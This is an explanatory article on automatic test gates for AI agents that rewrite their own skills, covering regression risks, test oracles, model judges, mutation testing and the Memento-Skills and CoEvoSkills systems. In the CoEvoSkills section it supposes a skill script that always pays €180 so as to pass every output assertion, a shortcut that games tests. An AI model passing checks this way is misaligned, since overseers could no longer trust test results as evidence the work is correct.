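# Automatic unit-test gates for agents that edit their own prompts and skills

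## What a test gate for agent skills is

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and calls tools, such as a database search or a payment function. Developers give agents skills, which are packages of instructions for common kinds of task, and some agents now rewrite their own skills after a failure. A test gate runs the new version of a skill on a set of test cases and saves the change only if the results are good enough.

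For example, an online shop might use an agent to answer refund requests. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of what model-based graders miss in agents' work, uses six versions of this job, listed in the table below with the correct result for each. The shop's skill might handle five of them correctly but get restocking fees wrong. When a customer returns a €200 item that carries a 10 percent fee, the agent refunds €200 instead of €180. A model reads the record of this failure and rewrites the skill so that the agent looks up the fee, subtracts it from the order total and issues the refund. To keep the skill short, the model also cuts an older paragraph on checking who owns the order, when they bought the item and whether the shop accepts returns of such items.

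| Request | Right result | Old skill | Edited skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | Full refund | Full refund | Full refund |
| Item with a restocking fee | Reduced refund | Full refund (wrong) | Reduced refund |
| Purchase older than the refund window | Hand over to a human | Hands over | Pays (wrong) |
| Non-refundable item | Hand over to a human | Hands over | Pays (wrong) |
| Another customer's order | Hand over to a human | Hands over | Pays (wrong) |
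| Order already refunded | Hand over to a human | Hands over | Payment tool refuses, agent hands over |

The edit fixes one case and breaks three. Nothing crashes, because the payment tool in *trajectory-judge* doesn't check eligibility. It checks only that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it, and that the amount is above zero and no more than the order total. If the shop reran only the complaint that prompted the edit, it would see €180 and save the new version.

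### The agent, the skill and the library

The agent's model stays the same, so everything the agent learns is stored in text and code, which people can read and undo. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes this sort of agent as a model with frozen weights, a library of skills that can change, and an operator that proposes changes to the library from experience. Microsoft's *SkillOpt* also leaves the model unchanged and treats the skill file as the trainable part of the system.

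The most common format for a skill is a folder. The *Specification* for Agent Skills, an open format that Anthropic introduced, requires the folder to hold a file named SKILL.md with a name, a description and the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. At the start, an agent sees only the name and description of each skill, roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and opens the other files if it needs them. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, points out that a model judges which skill matches, and no compiler confirms that the right one was triggered. A skill can therefore fail before the agent reads its instructions. According to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, a description that is too broad triggers the skill on the wrong tasks, and one that is too narrow never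 triggers it.

The skill library is the store from which one or more agents retrieve these folders. An edit is a change that a model proposes to an existing skill or prompt. Edits usually come from a loop in which an agent does a task, something goes wrong, a model rewrites the skill, and later tasks use the new text. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* describes one such loop at Warp, a software company. An agent there labels incoming reports of software issues using a skill that explains each label. On one report it missed the label for issues ready for a specification, and a maintainer left feedback for the loop to use.

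Some agents start the edit themselves. *SkillMaster* (2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated household noticed that its skill was wrong about microwaves. The skill instructed it to put the object inside before heating, but the simulator heated only objects that the agent was still holding. The agent corrected the instruction. On a similar heating task, the agent had spent eight confused steps at the microwave with the old version, and it finished heating in two with the new one. That is good evidence that the edit helps with heating, but one heating task cannot show how the edit affected the skill's other uses.

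### Why a fix breaks other cases

The model that writes an edit works from the record of a failure. That record mostly omits the behaviours the edit should leave unchanged, because they belong to tasks that went well. Yi and colleagues write that success on the motivating task does not specify which other behaviours the edit must preserve. They describe several ways an edit can cause damage. The model may narrow a skill's description to fit the current task and exclude an older use. It may replace a tool with one that gives similar-looking answers in different units, or drop a helper script that only some inputs need.

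People who maintain skills by hand have the same problem. Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *SkillLens*. One, a software engineer, said that after changing a routing rule to fix a failed case, they also have to check whether cases that used to succeed are now routed differently. Even rewording a step or removing a "verify" command can silently break an agent's behaviour, according to mgechev (2026) in *Unit Tests for AI Agent Skills*. Kundel and Chua (2026) add in *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* that an edited skill may skip a required step or leave stray files behind.

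Some systems try to prevent this in the instructions to the editor. *SkillEvo* (2026), which revises skills for customer support, forbids its editing model to patch tickets one by one. The model has to group the unresolved tickets into two to four root causes and revise the skills to address those. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) similarly tells human authors that a rule belongs in the brief for a single task if it can only apply to the input that produced it. This advice is sensible, but it would not have prevented the harm to the refund skill, which came from what the model removed and not from the rule about subtracting the restocking fee, which is general.

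The losses add up over many edits. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, call the result capability erosion. In one experiment, they let a model repeatedly rewrite an agent's workflow, including its prompts, to succeed on hard customer-service tasks. The freely rewritten workflow averaged 41.8 percent on the simple tasks it was first built for, against 52.8 percent for a version whose editor had to respect features of the original. The damage came from validation steps that the editor kept adding in response to failures, until the workflow rejected valid actions that looked slightly unusual.

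Yu and colleagues also give a short derivation showing why the size of a change is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on the new tasks, and *H* the curvature of the loss on the old ones, meaning how sharply old performance falls off in each direction. If the agent starts at its best on the old tasks, a small step of size η against *g* raises the old loss by about (η²/2)·*g*ᵀ*Hg*. A step of the same length can therefore barely change the old loss or raise it a lot, depending on how sensitive the old tasks are to its direction. A text file has no gradient, so this is only an analogy for skills, but it fits the refund case, where dropping one paragraph on eligibility did more harm than rewording the whole file would necessarily have done.

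A bad edit in a private library hurts one user's later tasks, but in a shared library it reaches everyone who retrieves the skill, including people whose requests had nothing to do with the original failure. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than a million open-source skills, describes systems that pool many users' records into shared updates, and warns that weakly supported lessons pollute the library as it grows. An edit can also break skills that it doesn't change. Two skills may call the same helper script or tool, so that renaming one argument disables both, and narrowing one skill's trigger may send its requests to a weaker related skill.

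An agent sometimes fails for reasons other than a faulty skill. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) run a food-delivery customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Before repairing anything, they sort its failures into model errors and defects in skills, tools or the surrounding software. If the shop's database had returned the wrong fee, rewriting the refund skill would apply a workaround for that error to every later refund.

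### Tests and their oracles

In ordinary programming, a unit test is a small check on one piece of code. It has an input and an oracle, which determines whether the result is right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, gives the example of a function that recognises leap years. Anyone can run the function on the year 1900, but to judge the answer, the oracle needs some source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. In the refund case, the input is a request to return a €200 item with a 10 percent fee, and the oracle is the statement that the agent must pay exactly €180.

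A synthetic test is one that a model writes. Models easily produce plausible inputs, but it is harder to establish the expected result, such as the €180. That result can come from a specification, such as the shop's written policy. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a case from a retail benchmark whose policy allows refunds only to the original means of payment or to a gift card on file. A customer who paid by gift card asks for a $989.70 refund to a Mastercard, and a test based on the policy fails any version of the agent that agrees.

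The test writer can also take expected results from past behaviour, by running the old skill, recording what it did and treating the record as correct. This takes little work and needs no policy document, but Mughal and Bilal note that such an oracle catches later changes and misses faults that are already present. The old refund skill wrongly paid €200 on the item with the fee, so a test based on that behaviour would reject the edit because of its one improvement.

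A reference answer comes from outside the skill, for instance from a person who worked it out or from a separate program that does the same job. The more independent it is, the more useful it is. If one model writes several solutions and the answer they agree on is used as the reference, the solutions may all share a mistake.

The last common option is a model judge, a language model that reads the result and gives a verdict. Mughal and Bilal point out that using a model judge doesn't determine what the verdict is based on. The judge may be given the refund policy, or it may rely on what it learned in training. A line of test code can also encode either the policy or a model's guess at it, and look the same in both cases. Just over half of the studies in Mughal and Bilal's review reach verdicts without any specification.

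An oracle does not have to be complete. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), from work at Meta, requires an oracle only to determine whether a given test should pass on a given version of the software. A test writer who has never seen the fee schedule can still specify that a request for someone else's order must not lead to a payment. The weakest oracle checks only that the software doesn't crash. It can miss silent errors of meaning, as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) observes, and all four wrong refunds in the table are errors of this kind.

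### Regression tests and the gate

A regression is something that worked before an edit and fails after it. A regression test therefore needs a comparison with earlier behaviour, but many tests in use check only whether the new version works. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026), a system that builds skills for scientific work, checks that a candidate runs as declared, works with the infrastructure it depends on and gives stable output on made-up data. That is reasonable for a new skill because, as *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023) notes, new functionality has no earlier behaviour to compare with. An edited skill does have earlier behaviour. The restocking-fee test shows whether the refund edit did its job, and the other five rows of the table show whether it broke anything that worked before.

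Some teams test for quality and regressions separately. Anthropic reports that Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs a test suite for each. On a smaller scale, the Claude Code handbook tells people who edit a skill to rerun it in fresh sessions on the case that failed, an earlier case and one the skill has not been run on before.

Based on the test results, the gate adds the edit to the library, returns it to the model for repair, or discards it permanently. Some gates involve a person. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* advises teams to review any skill change that lowers the pass rate before merging it, and to turn every production incident into a permanent regression test.

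A gate can make two kinds of error. A missed regression is a harmful edit that the gate accepts, such as the refund edit when the only test covers the restocking fee. A false rollback is a harmless or useful edit that it rejects, such as a correct fix for the fee when the test expects €200. Judging a gate requires both rates, because a gate that accepts everything has no false rollbacks and one that rejects everything misses no regressions. Rejecting everything would also leave the agent overpaying every customer whose item carries a fee. Adding tests makes a gate more likely to catch harmful edits, but also more likely to reject a good edit because a test's oracle is wrong.

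### Testing text that a model runs

The term "unit test" fits the scripts in a skill folder better than the instructions. A script that subtracts 10 percent from €200 returns €180 every time. Destefanis argues that the instructions have no behaviour until a model reads them, so any test exercises the model and the skill together, and the output can differ between runs. Destefanis would judge a skill by its pass rate over several runs, usually with a rubric or a model judge instead of an exact expected value.

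mgechev published a log of an agent doing the same task with the same skill five times. A script that checked the outcome gave full marks on every run. A model judge that checked whether the agent had followed the right workflow gave 1.0, then 0.7, then zero three times. The combined scores ranged from 1.00 down to 0.70, yet the tool's summary listed all five runs as successes. For regressions, mgechev recommends requiring the agent to succeed on every run. This standard catches flaky skills, but it also penalises edits for bad luck. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) audited 27 accepted skill edits over repeated trials. None made a previously solved task fail consistently, but after eight of them such a task failed at least once. Whether those eight count as regressions depends on the standard, and a gate that runs each test once cannot distinguish consistent failures from occasional ones.

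Researchers usually check the quality of the tests themselves with mutation testing, in which they plant faults on purpose and count how many the tests detect. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the tests kill it if its output differs from the expected output. *STMutants* (2026) applied this to test suites that language models had written for industrial control programs, running each suite first on the original program and then on the faulty copies. For prompts, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which one role derives behavioural tests, another revises the prompt, and a third alters the agent's behaviour to see whether the tests detect the change.

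A mutant that survives does not always reveal a weak test, because the change may be harmless. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) addresses this by having a model write faults that target gaps in an existing test suite, then running a much larger suite to confirm that the surviving mutants are faulty. These mutants can only be used to measure missed regressions. To measure false rollbacks, a researcher must also plant harmless edits and count how many the gate rejects.

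Variation between an agent's runs also affects mutation testing. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) ran every suite three times on both the original and the mutant and took the majority result, for 1,084 mutants of ten workflows. The baseline suites were worst at detecting the removal of a restriction, a rule that forbids an agent from doing something. They detected between 19 and 28 percent of these removals, while another suite in the comparison detected all of them. The refund edit contains much the same fault, and a suite made up only of requests that the shop should pay would never detect it.

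## Memento-Skills: one generated test before an edited skill is saved

In March 2026, researchers from several universities released Memento-Skills, an agent system that rewrites its own skills after failures. Its gate runs one synthetic test on a rewritten skill before the system saves it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes the gate as protection against regressions and says it runs before changes reach the system's global library. One test is the minimum for any such gate, so Memento-Skills is a good starting point for working out how much protection each further test adds.

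The agent begins with five basic skills, including searching the web and using a command line. The published experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash as the underlying model.

### From a failed task to a saved edit

The system works through a failure in seven steps:

1. A component called the router picks a skill for the task, and the agent attempts the task with it.
2. If the attempt fails, a model called the orchestrator reads the record of the run and blames one skill.
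3. The orchestrator rewrites that skill's files, which can mean the instructions, the code or both.
4. A model writes one synthetic test for the rewritten skill.
5. The agent runs the test with the rewritten skill, and a model judge decides whether the result is acceptable.
6. The system saves the new files if the judge approves, and restores the old ones if it doesn't.
7. The agent tries the original task again.

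The system also keeps a running score for each skill, which rises when a task succeeds and falls when one fails.

Suppose the online shop with the faulty refund skill used this procedure. The orchestrator would identify the refund skill as the cause, add the fee calculation and cut the paragraph on eligibility. After a complaint about a restocking fee, the model might well write a test about another fee, such as a 20 percent deduction on a €150 item. The agent would refund €120, the judge would approve, and the system would save the edit. The retry would then give the original customer the correct €180. Both checks cover the fee calculation, but neither involves a late purchase or somebody else's order, so they would miss the loss of the eligibility paragraph.

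Yi and colleagues write that systems for improving skills typically accept a candidate after rerunning the task that prompted it. Memento-Skills adds one more input to that check, which helps only if it exercises behaviour that the original task did not.

Step 2 can also go wrong because the router may be at fault. In an example from VentureBeat, a router picks a password-reset script for a refund request because both documents use the same business vocabulary. Memento-Skills uses a router trained to avoid such mistakes. Its first choice was a suitable skill in 58 percent of tasks, against 29 percent for a standard keyword search. In the other 42 percent, a failure may be weak evidence about the quality of the skill used. If the orchestrator blamed the password-reset skill for a failed refund, it might rewrite that skill to handle refunds. The rewritten skill would then pass a synthetic test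 about refunds but work less well for customers who had forgotten their passwords.

### What a pass or a failure means

The gate runs only the updated skill, so it can't tell whether the edit introduced a fault or the fault was already there. If the test is too hard for both versions, the gate rejects an edit that did no harm, and the library keeps the old version, which is no better on the test and worse on the task that prompted the edit.

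A judge given the shop's written policy could detect that refunding a late return is wrong, but one that relied on the edited skill would miss the error, because the edit removed the paragraph that mentions the refund window. Jun Wang, one of the developers, told VentureBeat that for reliable self-improvement "we need a well-designed evaluation or judge system". Wang was speaking of self-improving agents in general, but the point applies especially to a gate where one judgement decides the outcome.

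Even a correct verdict may be weak evidence of whether the skill works. With the trained router, agents completed 80 percent of tasks, although the router's first choice was suitable in only 58 percent. At least 22 percent of the tasks therefore succeeded without a suitable first choice. The agent may have turned to another skill or relied on what the model already knew. Likewise, if the model can answer a test question without help, it may pass with a damaged skill, and the damage will show only on harder tasks.

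It is also unclear how much of the library the gate covers. According to the written description, all changes to skills pass through the gate, but the pseudocode lists the gate beside edits to existing skills. New skills come to make up most of the library, which grew from five skills to 41 in one experiment and to 235 in another. A new skill can cause a regression if the router starts sending it requests that an older skill handled well. A test that runs the new skill directly would not detect this.

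### The benchmark results

The developers tested Memento-Skills on two benchmarks. General AI Assistants (GAIA) contains varied questions that require web browsing, other tools and several steps of reasoning. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions in eight academic subjects. On each benchmark, the agent first built its library on training questions, with up to three retries after a failure, and then answered unseen questions.

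| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 100 | 788 |
| Training success on first attempt | 65.1% | 30.8% |
| Training success by the third round of retries | 91.6% | 54.5% |
| Test questions | 65 | 342 |
| Test accuracy of the comparison system | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Test accuracy of Memento-Skills | 66.0% | 38.7% |

The comparison system retrieves skills, uses them and collects feedback, but it never attributes a failure to a skill, rewrites a skill or creates one. The gains of 13.7 and 20.8 points therefore combine the effects of all the changes to the library, and they would look much the same if the gate had approved everything. To measure the gate's own effect, the developers would have to run the full system on the same failures with the gate switched off.

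The gain on GAIA is also uncertain, because 13.7 points is about nine questions out of 65. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −3 to 30 points. Both systems answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could narrow that range. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same calculation gives an interval of about 14 to 27 points, which is strong evidence that changing the skills helped.

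Neither score shows how many regressions got into the library. On GAIA, the developers found that the agent never used most of the improved skills during the test, because no test question was similar enough to the training question behind them. Any damage to those unused skills would not have affected the score. The agent reused skills more often on Humanity's Last Exam, for example from one biology question to another, but that score combines gains and losses. A library that gained 25 points from good edits and lost four to bad ones would get the same score as one that gained 21 and lost nothing.

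The rising training scores have a similar limitation. If the agent retries only the questions it got wrong, the training score won't fall when an edit makes it fail a question it previously got right. The developers said that checking whether a skill solves its task without breaking anything else would need a properly isolated test environment, and they left this to future work.

### How many tests a gate needs

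Without measurements of the gate, simple probability gives an idea of what one test can achieve. Let *p* be the share of possible test inputs on which an edit has broken the skill. One test, drawn at random and judged correctly, misses the regression with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* tests are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one catches it is

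1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a tenth of all refund requests are ones the shop should now refuse but pays. One test then has a 10 percent chance of catching the faulty edit. Eight tests, the number that Yi and colleagues store with each skill, have a 57 percent chance. The table gives the corresponding chances for a more common fault and a rarer one.

| Share of inputs broken | Caught by 1 test | Caught by 8 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
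|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | 5 |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 29 |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 299 |

When *p* is small, the last column is close to 3 divided by *p*. A gate with a handful of random tests can therefore stop edits that badly damage a skill, but it will usually miss edits that break only an uncommon case. A single test is unreliable even against severe damage, since an edit that breaks 90 percent of requests still passes one time in ten.

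The formula also shows that passing one test is weak evidence that an edit is harmless. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposed edits each break a tenth of the skill's inputs and the other 80 are harmless. With one perfectly judged test per edit, the gate stops two of the harmful edits on average and saves the other 18 along with the 80 harmless ones. The share of harmful edits falls from 20 percent of proposed edits to about 18 percent of saved edits. With eight tests per edit, it falls to just under 10 percent.

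### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the oracle has been perfect. A real judge sometimes accepts a wrong result and sometimes rejects a right one. Let *s* be the chance that it fails a wrong result, and *a* the chance that it fails a correct one. A test of a harmful edit then fails with probability

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*a*.

A test can reject a harmful edit because it reaches the broken behaviour, or because it raises a false alarm on an input that the edit left intact. Suppose each of *n* independent tests rejects a harmful edit with probability *q* and a good edit with probability *a*. If every test has to pass, the gate rejects the harmful edit with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ and the good edit with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

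Suppose the judge detects 85 percent of wrong results and fails 5 percent of correct ones, and a harmful edit again breaks 10 percent of the inputs.

| Number of tests | Harmful edits rejected | Good edits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 5% |
| 8 | 67% | 34% |
| 29 | 98% | 77% |

If the judge wrongly fails one correct result in twenty, a gate with eight tests blocks a third of the good edits. With 29 tests, the number that gave a 95 percent chance of detection with a perfect oracle, the gate blocks more than three quarters of them, and the agent would hardly improve at all. The gap between the rejection rates for harmful and good edits is widest at about eleven tests and shrinks after that. Some harmful edits are also rejected by luck. With a single test, about a third of their rejections are false alarms on inputs that the edit did not affect.

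A gate can reduce false rollbacks by requiring more evidence before it rejects an edit. If it requires two failures out of eight, it blocks only 6 percent of good edits, but it also stops only 28 percent of harmful ones. On these assumptions, it works better to rerun each failed test and count the failure only if the test fails again. The gate then blocks 2 percent of good edits and stops 46 percent of harmful ones. This improvement depends on the judge's errors being random. If the judge misreads the same sentence of the refund policy every time, rerunning the test repeats the error.

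When a single model was the judge, Yi and colleagues' gate with eight stored tests rejected 12 to 14 percent of harmless edits and accepted 14 to 16 percent of harmful ones. The rate for harmless edits is well below the 34 percent in the table, probably because ordinary code decides some of the tests and many failures lead to a repair attempt before the gate rejects an edit. Judge errors still matter in practice, even with more tests than Memento-Skills uses.

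### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but tests written by one model may resemble each other. Suppose that for half of all regressions, the model never writes a test for the affected kind of request, while for the other half, each test has a 20 percent chance of catching the fault. The average chance for a single test is still 10 percent, but eight tests catch 42 percent of regressions instead of 57 percent, and 29 tests catch 50 percent instead of 95 percent. More tests from the same model cannot raise the figure above 50 percent.

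This problem is worse if the same model writes the edit and the tests, since it may miss the same case in both. A different model or a person might include requests that the first model missed. Real requests from the skill's past use can also help, because they don't depend on which requests a model tends to generate.

Similar tests also produce fewer false rollbacks than the formula predicts. If the judge counts the same harmless feature as a failure in every test, it wrongly blocks the same few edits each time, and the share of good edits blocked stays closer to 5 percent than to 34 percent. But those few edits may never be saved, because the judge fails each new attempt for the same reason.

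Some regressions appear only on some runs. If an edit affects a tenth of inputs and makes the agent fail on them half the time, each test has a 5 percent chance of catching it. Eight tests together have a 34 percent chance, compared with 57 percent if the agent always failed on those inputs. Running the same eight inputs several times would bring the chance closer to 57 percent, but wouldn't reveal failures on inputs the tests leave out.

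Repeated attempts also weaken a gate. If an agent proposes three edits in a row that each break the same tenth of inputs, and each edit faces eight newly written tests, a gate with a perfect judge has a 57 percent chance of stopping any one edit. It has only an 18 percent chance of stopping all three, so the chance that at least one harmful edit gets into the library is 82 percent. With one test per edit, as in Memento-Skills, that chance rises to 99.9 percent.

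The share *p* also refers to the inputs that a test writer produces, which may differ from the requests that users send. A writer that produces mostly ordinary cases will rarely test a request for another customer's order, even if such requests arrive every day. One that targets likely failures can do much better than a random draw. If it compares the old and new refund skills and finds that the paragraph on eligibility is missing, it can write a test for that paragraph, and that one test may be enough to catch the fault.

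Memento-Skills already uses a similar method to train its router, but not in its gate. A model that sees only a skill's name and description writes requests that should lead to that skill, along with "hard negatives", which use the same terminology but need a different tool. A second model reads the full skill file and filters out unsuitable requests. The gate's prompt could likewise ask for requests that look like the skill's usual work but call for a different action. For the refund skill, one request to refund a late purchase would expose the bad edit on the first run, if the judge had the shop's policy to check the payment against.

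## CoEvoSkills: a separate model session writes the tests for a new skill

A new skill has no earlier behaviour to compare against, so the expected results for its tests have to come from the task description and any documents supplied with the task. CoEvoSkills, released in April 2026, uses one session of a model to write the skill and another session of the same model to write the tests. The session that writes the tests never sees the skill or the reasoning behind it. This is meant to keep the skill writer's mistakes out of the tests.

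### How other systems check new skills

Agents were checking new tools before storing them a few years earlier. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, kept a library of small programs. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model wrote each program, verified it and revised it using feedback from the game. Letting a model check its own programs is fairly safe in Minecraft, because the state of the game shows whether a program for making a pickaxe has produced one. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), Cai and colleagues had a model write a Python function from a few solved examples and test it on further solved examples. The examples included the expected results, so the model didn't have to work them out.

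SkillWeaver (2025) applied the idea to websites. Its agents discover useful procedures on a site, practise them, and package them as functions that later agents can call. *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) notes that SkillWeaver's agents sometimes failed because they chose the wrong function or gave it the wrong parameters. A test that calls the function directly would miss both mistakes.

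MUSE-Autoskill, which researchers at ByteDance released in May 2026, has an explicit gate. When its agent creates a skill, the package may include a folder of tests, which the system runs in a sandbox. The skill can't enter the library until they pass. After a failure, the agent reads the error, patches the skill and tries again. Skills without tests get a weaker check, based on trial runs in the sandbox and evidence from the task that the skill came from.

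Of the 50 packages that Lin and colleagues examined, only four contained tests, and 45 consisted of just a SKILL.md file. On 75 tasks, the agent scored 47.0 percent without skills and 53.4 percent with the skills it had written. Because so few skills had tests, this improvement is little evidence that the gate helps.

One MUSE-Autoskill skill lowered the agent's score from 80 percent to 20 percent on a task about controlling a heating and cooling system. The skill contained a copied calibration routine that suited the sensor noise in the original run but sometimes produced unstable settings when the noise differed. The skill would pass a check against the original run, because that is the one case where the routine is known to work.

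### What each session sees

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses two model sessions, called the generator and the verifier. The generator writes a complete skill folder, with instructions and scripts, and uses it to do the task. The verifier then tests the output files, such as a completed spreadsheet or a text file containing a number.

| | Generator | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | Yes | Yes |
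| Input files and background documents | Yes | Yes |
| Output files | Yes | Yes |
| The skill's instructions and code | Yes | No |
| The generator's reasoning | Yes | No |
| Generated tests | Reports on failures | Yes |
| Content of the benchmark's hidden tests | No | No |

The verifier writes its tests as assertions, which are lines of code that are either true or false of the output. For an output *y* and a suite *V* of assertions *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, the pass rate is

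(1/|*V*|) · Σₖ **1**[*e*ₖ(*y*)],

where |*V*| is the number of assertions and **1**[*e*ₖ(*y*)] equals 1 if assertion *k* holds and 0 if it doesn't. The generator has to reach a pass rate of exactly 1. With 20 assertions, a single failure gives 0.95 and sends the skill back for repair.

Separating the sessions prevents the verifier from seeing the generator's reasoning when it writes the tests. If the generator has decided that restocking fees don't apply to damaged goods, the verifier won't read its argument and adopt it. However, both sessions use the same model and the same documents, so they may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The verifier also writes its first tests after seeing the first output, so a plausible but wrong refund amount there could influence what it takes to be correct.

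Isolation also has a drawback, because the verifier can't see how the skill reached its answer. Suppose the task concerns a single €200 order with a 10 percent fee, and the skill contains a script that always pays €180. The script would pass every assertion about the output, as well as a hidden test that checks the same order, and the loop never runs the skill on a second order. Lin and colleagues inspected MUSE-Autoskill's 50 packages for such shortcuts and found no hard-coded answers, although some skills relied on fixed file names or on numerical ranges from the original run.

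### Repairs and harder tests

The loop in CoEvoSkills works as follows:

1. The generator writes a skill and uses it on the task.
2. The verifier writes a suite of assertions from the instruction, the inputs and the output.
3. If an assertion fails, the verifier reports which tests failed, the likely cause and some suggested changes. The generator revises the skill and runs it again. The verifier can't change the suite during these repairs, so it is a frozen suite.
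4. Once every assertion passes, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's hidden tests to the new output.
5. If the hidden tests pass, the loop ends. If they fail, the generator learns only that they failed. The verifier writes a harder suite, and the loop returns to step 3.

The system allows at most five rounds of hidden tests and 15 repairs per task. It also stops when the generator's conversation fills 70 percent of the model's context window.

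Freezing the suite means the generator can only get past a failed assertion by changing the skill. If the verifier could revise its tests after each failure, it might drop a correct test that was hard to satisfy. But a wrong assertion also stays in place, and the generator may use up its repairs trying to satisfy it.

If no version of a skill passes all the hidden tests, CoEvoSkills returns the one that passed the largest share. In the published pseudocode, if no version scores above zero, it returns the first draft. That is reasonable for a benchmark, where a wrong skill is no worse than no skill. A shared library would need an extra rule to save nothing if the loop reaches its limits before any version passes all the tests.

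Zhang and colleagues trace the loop through one astronomy task. The agent had to find how long a planet takes to orbit its star, to five decimal places, from measurements of the star's brightness.

| Round | Generated tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 15 | Not run |
| 2 | 15 of 15 | Not run (the generator had left required steps unfinished) |
| 3 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 4 |
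| 5 | 19 of 22 | Not run |
| 6 | 22 of 22 | 4 of 4 |

In round 3, the verifier made its own estimate of the orbital period and accepted any answer within 1 percent of it. The period is about 3.24 days, so the generated tests allowed an error of roughly 0.03 days, thousands of times more than the hidden tests did. The verifier checked the right quantity but had no information about how precise the answer had to be.

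The opposite error occurred in round 5. The generator had switched to a method that models the shape of the dip in brightness more realistically, and it found a period of 3.24156 days. The verifier's cruder method gave 3.24158 days, so the verifier rejected the better answer. A disagreement in the fifth decimal place doesn't by itself show which session is wrong. Zhang and colleagues' table lists this round as a regression that the verifier caught, but their written account describes a false alarm.

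The hidden tests showed that the first method was inadequate. Zhang and colleagues think that without this feedback, the agent would have kept adjusting that method indefinitely. They also describe the agent reacting to repeated scores of 75 percent, although the design is supposed to reveal only a pass or fail. If the generator did see the score, it had evidence that it was close to a solution.

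### Where the 40-point gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the system on SkillsBench, a set of practical tasks in fields such as software, finance and science. Each task comes with fixed tests that the agent never sees, and a run succeeds only if it passes all of them. They excluded two tasks that they couldn't reproduce reliably, leaving 85. The scores below are for Claude Opus 4.6.

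| Condition | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 30.6% |
| Model writes its own skills in one pass | 32.0% |
| Anthropic's skill-creator, which tests and revises its own drafts | 34.1% |
| CoEvoSkills without the verifier | 41.1% |
| Background documents, but no skill | 42.4% |
| Human-written skills | 53.5% |
| Full CoEvoSkills | 71.1% |

The full system scored 40.5 points higher than the agent without skills and 17.6 points higher than the agent with human-written ones. In the version without the verifier, the generator submitted its skill directly to the hidden tests, learned whether it had passed, and tried again up to five times. This version did no better than an agent that only read the background documents. The two scores come from single runs on about 85 tasks, and each has a standard error of around five points, so the small difference between them is not meaningful. The 30-point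 difference between the versions with and without the verifier is far too large to attribute to sampling error.

Telling the generator that a skill failed appears to help little without an explanation of what went wrong. The verifier's reports supply that explanation, even though some of its tests are wrong. Part of the gain may also come from extra effort, because the full system can make up to 15 repairs and the version without the verifier gets only five attempts. Giving that version the same limit would separate the two effects.

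None of these experiments measures the value of isolation. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues would have to keep the verifier but show it the skill's code and the generator's reasoning. The experiment behind the 30-point gain removed the whole verifier, although *Surrogate Verifier*, a skills.sh page for a community skill based on the method, attributes the gain to isolation. The skill-creator result of 34.1 percent is not a clean comparison either, because the single session that tests its own work also receives no signal from the hidden tests. Other experiments, on tests for ordinary code, measure more directly what happens when the test writer sees the code.

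The final score also doesn't measure how well a skill works on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues scored each skill on the one task it was written for, with the same hidden tests that had determined when to stop. The score shows that a new agent can often repeat the solution with the skill's help, but not that the astronomy skill, for example, would work for another star. Giving the same skills to six other models raised their scores by 35 to 44 points, which is good evidence that the skills are not tied to one model, but those models also worked on the same tasks.

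A skill that passed once did not always pass again on the same task. During the loop, 75 of the 85 tasks (88 percent) reached a perfect score on the hidden tests, but later runs with the finished skills averaged 71.1 percent. The skills that had once passed every hidden test therefore failed in about 19 percent of later runs if the other ten tasks never succeeded, and in more if any of them did.

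### Building skills without hidden tests

The hidden tests give CoEvoSkills outside information. Their result is only a pass or a failure, but it shows when the generated tests are too weak. A deployed agent may have nothing similar. For example, a shop would hear from a customer who received too little, but one who received €200 instead of €180 is unlikely to complain.

CoEvoSkills reports an average of 2.4 rounds of hidden tests per task, with a maximum of five, so at least 29 of the 85 tasks must have needed more than one round. In each of those tasks, the skill passed all the generated tests and then failed the hidden ones. A system that relied only on its own tests would have stopped there and saved a faulty skill.

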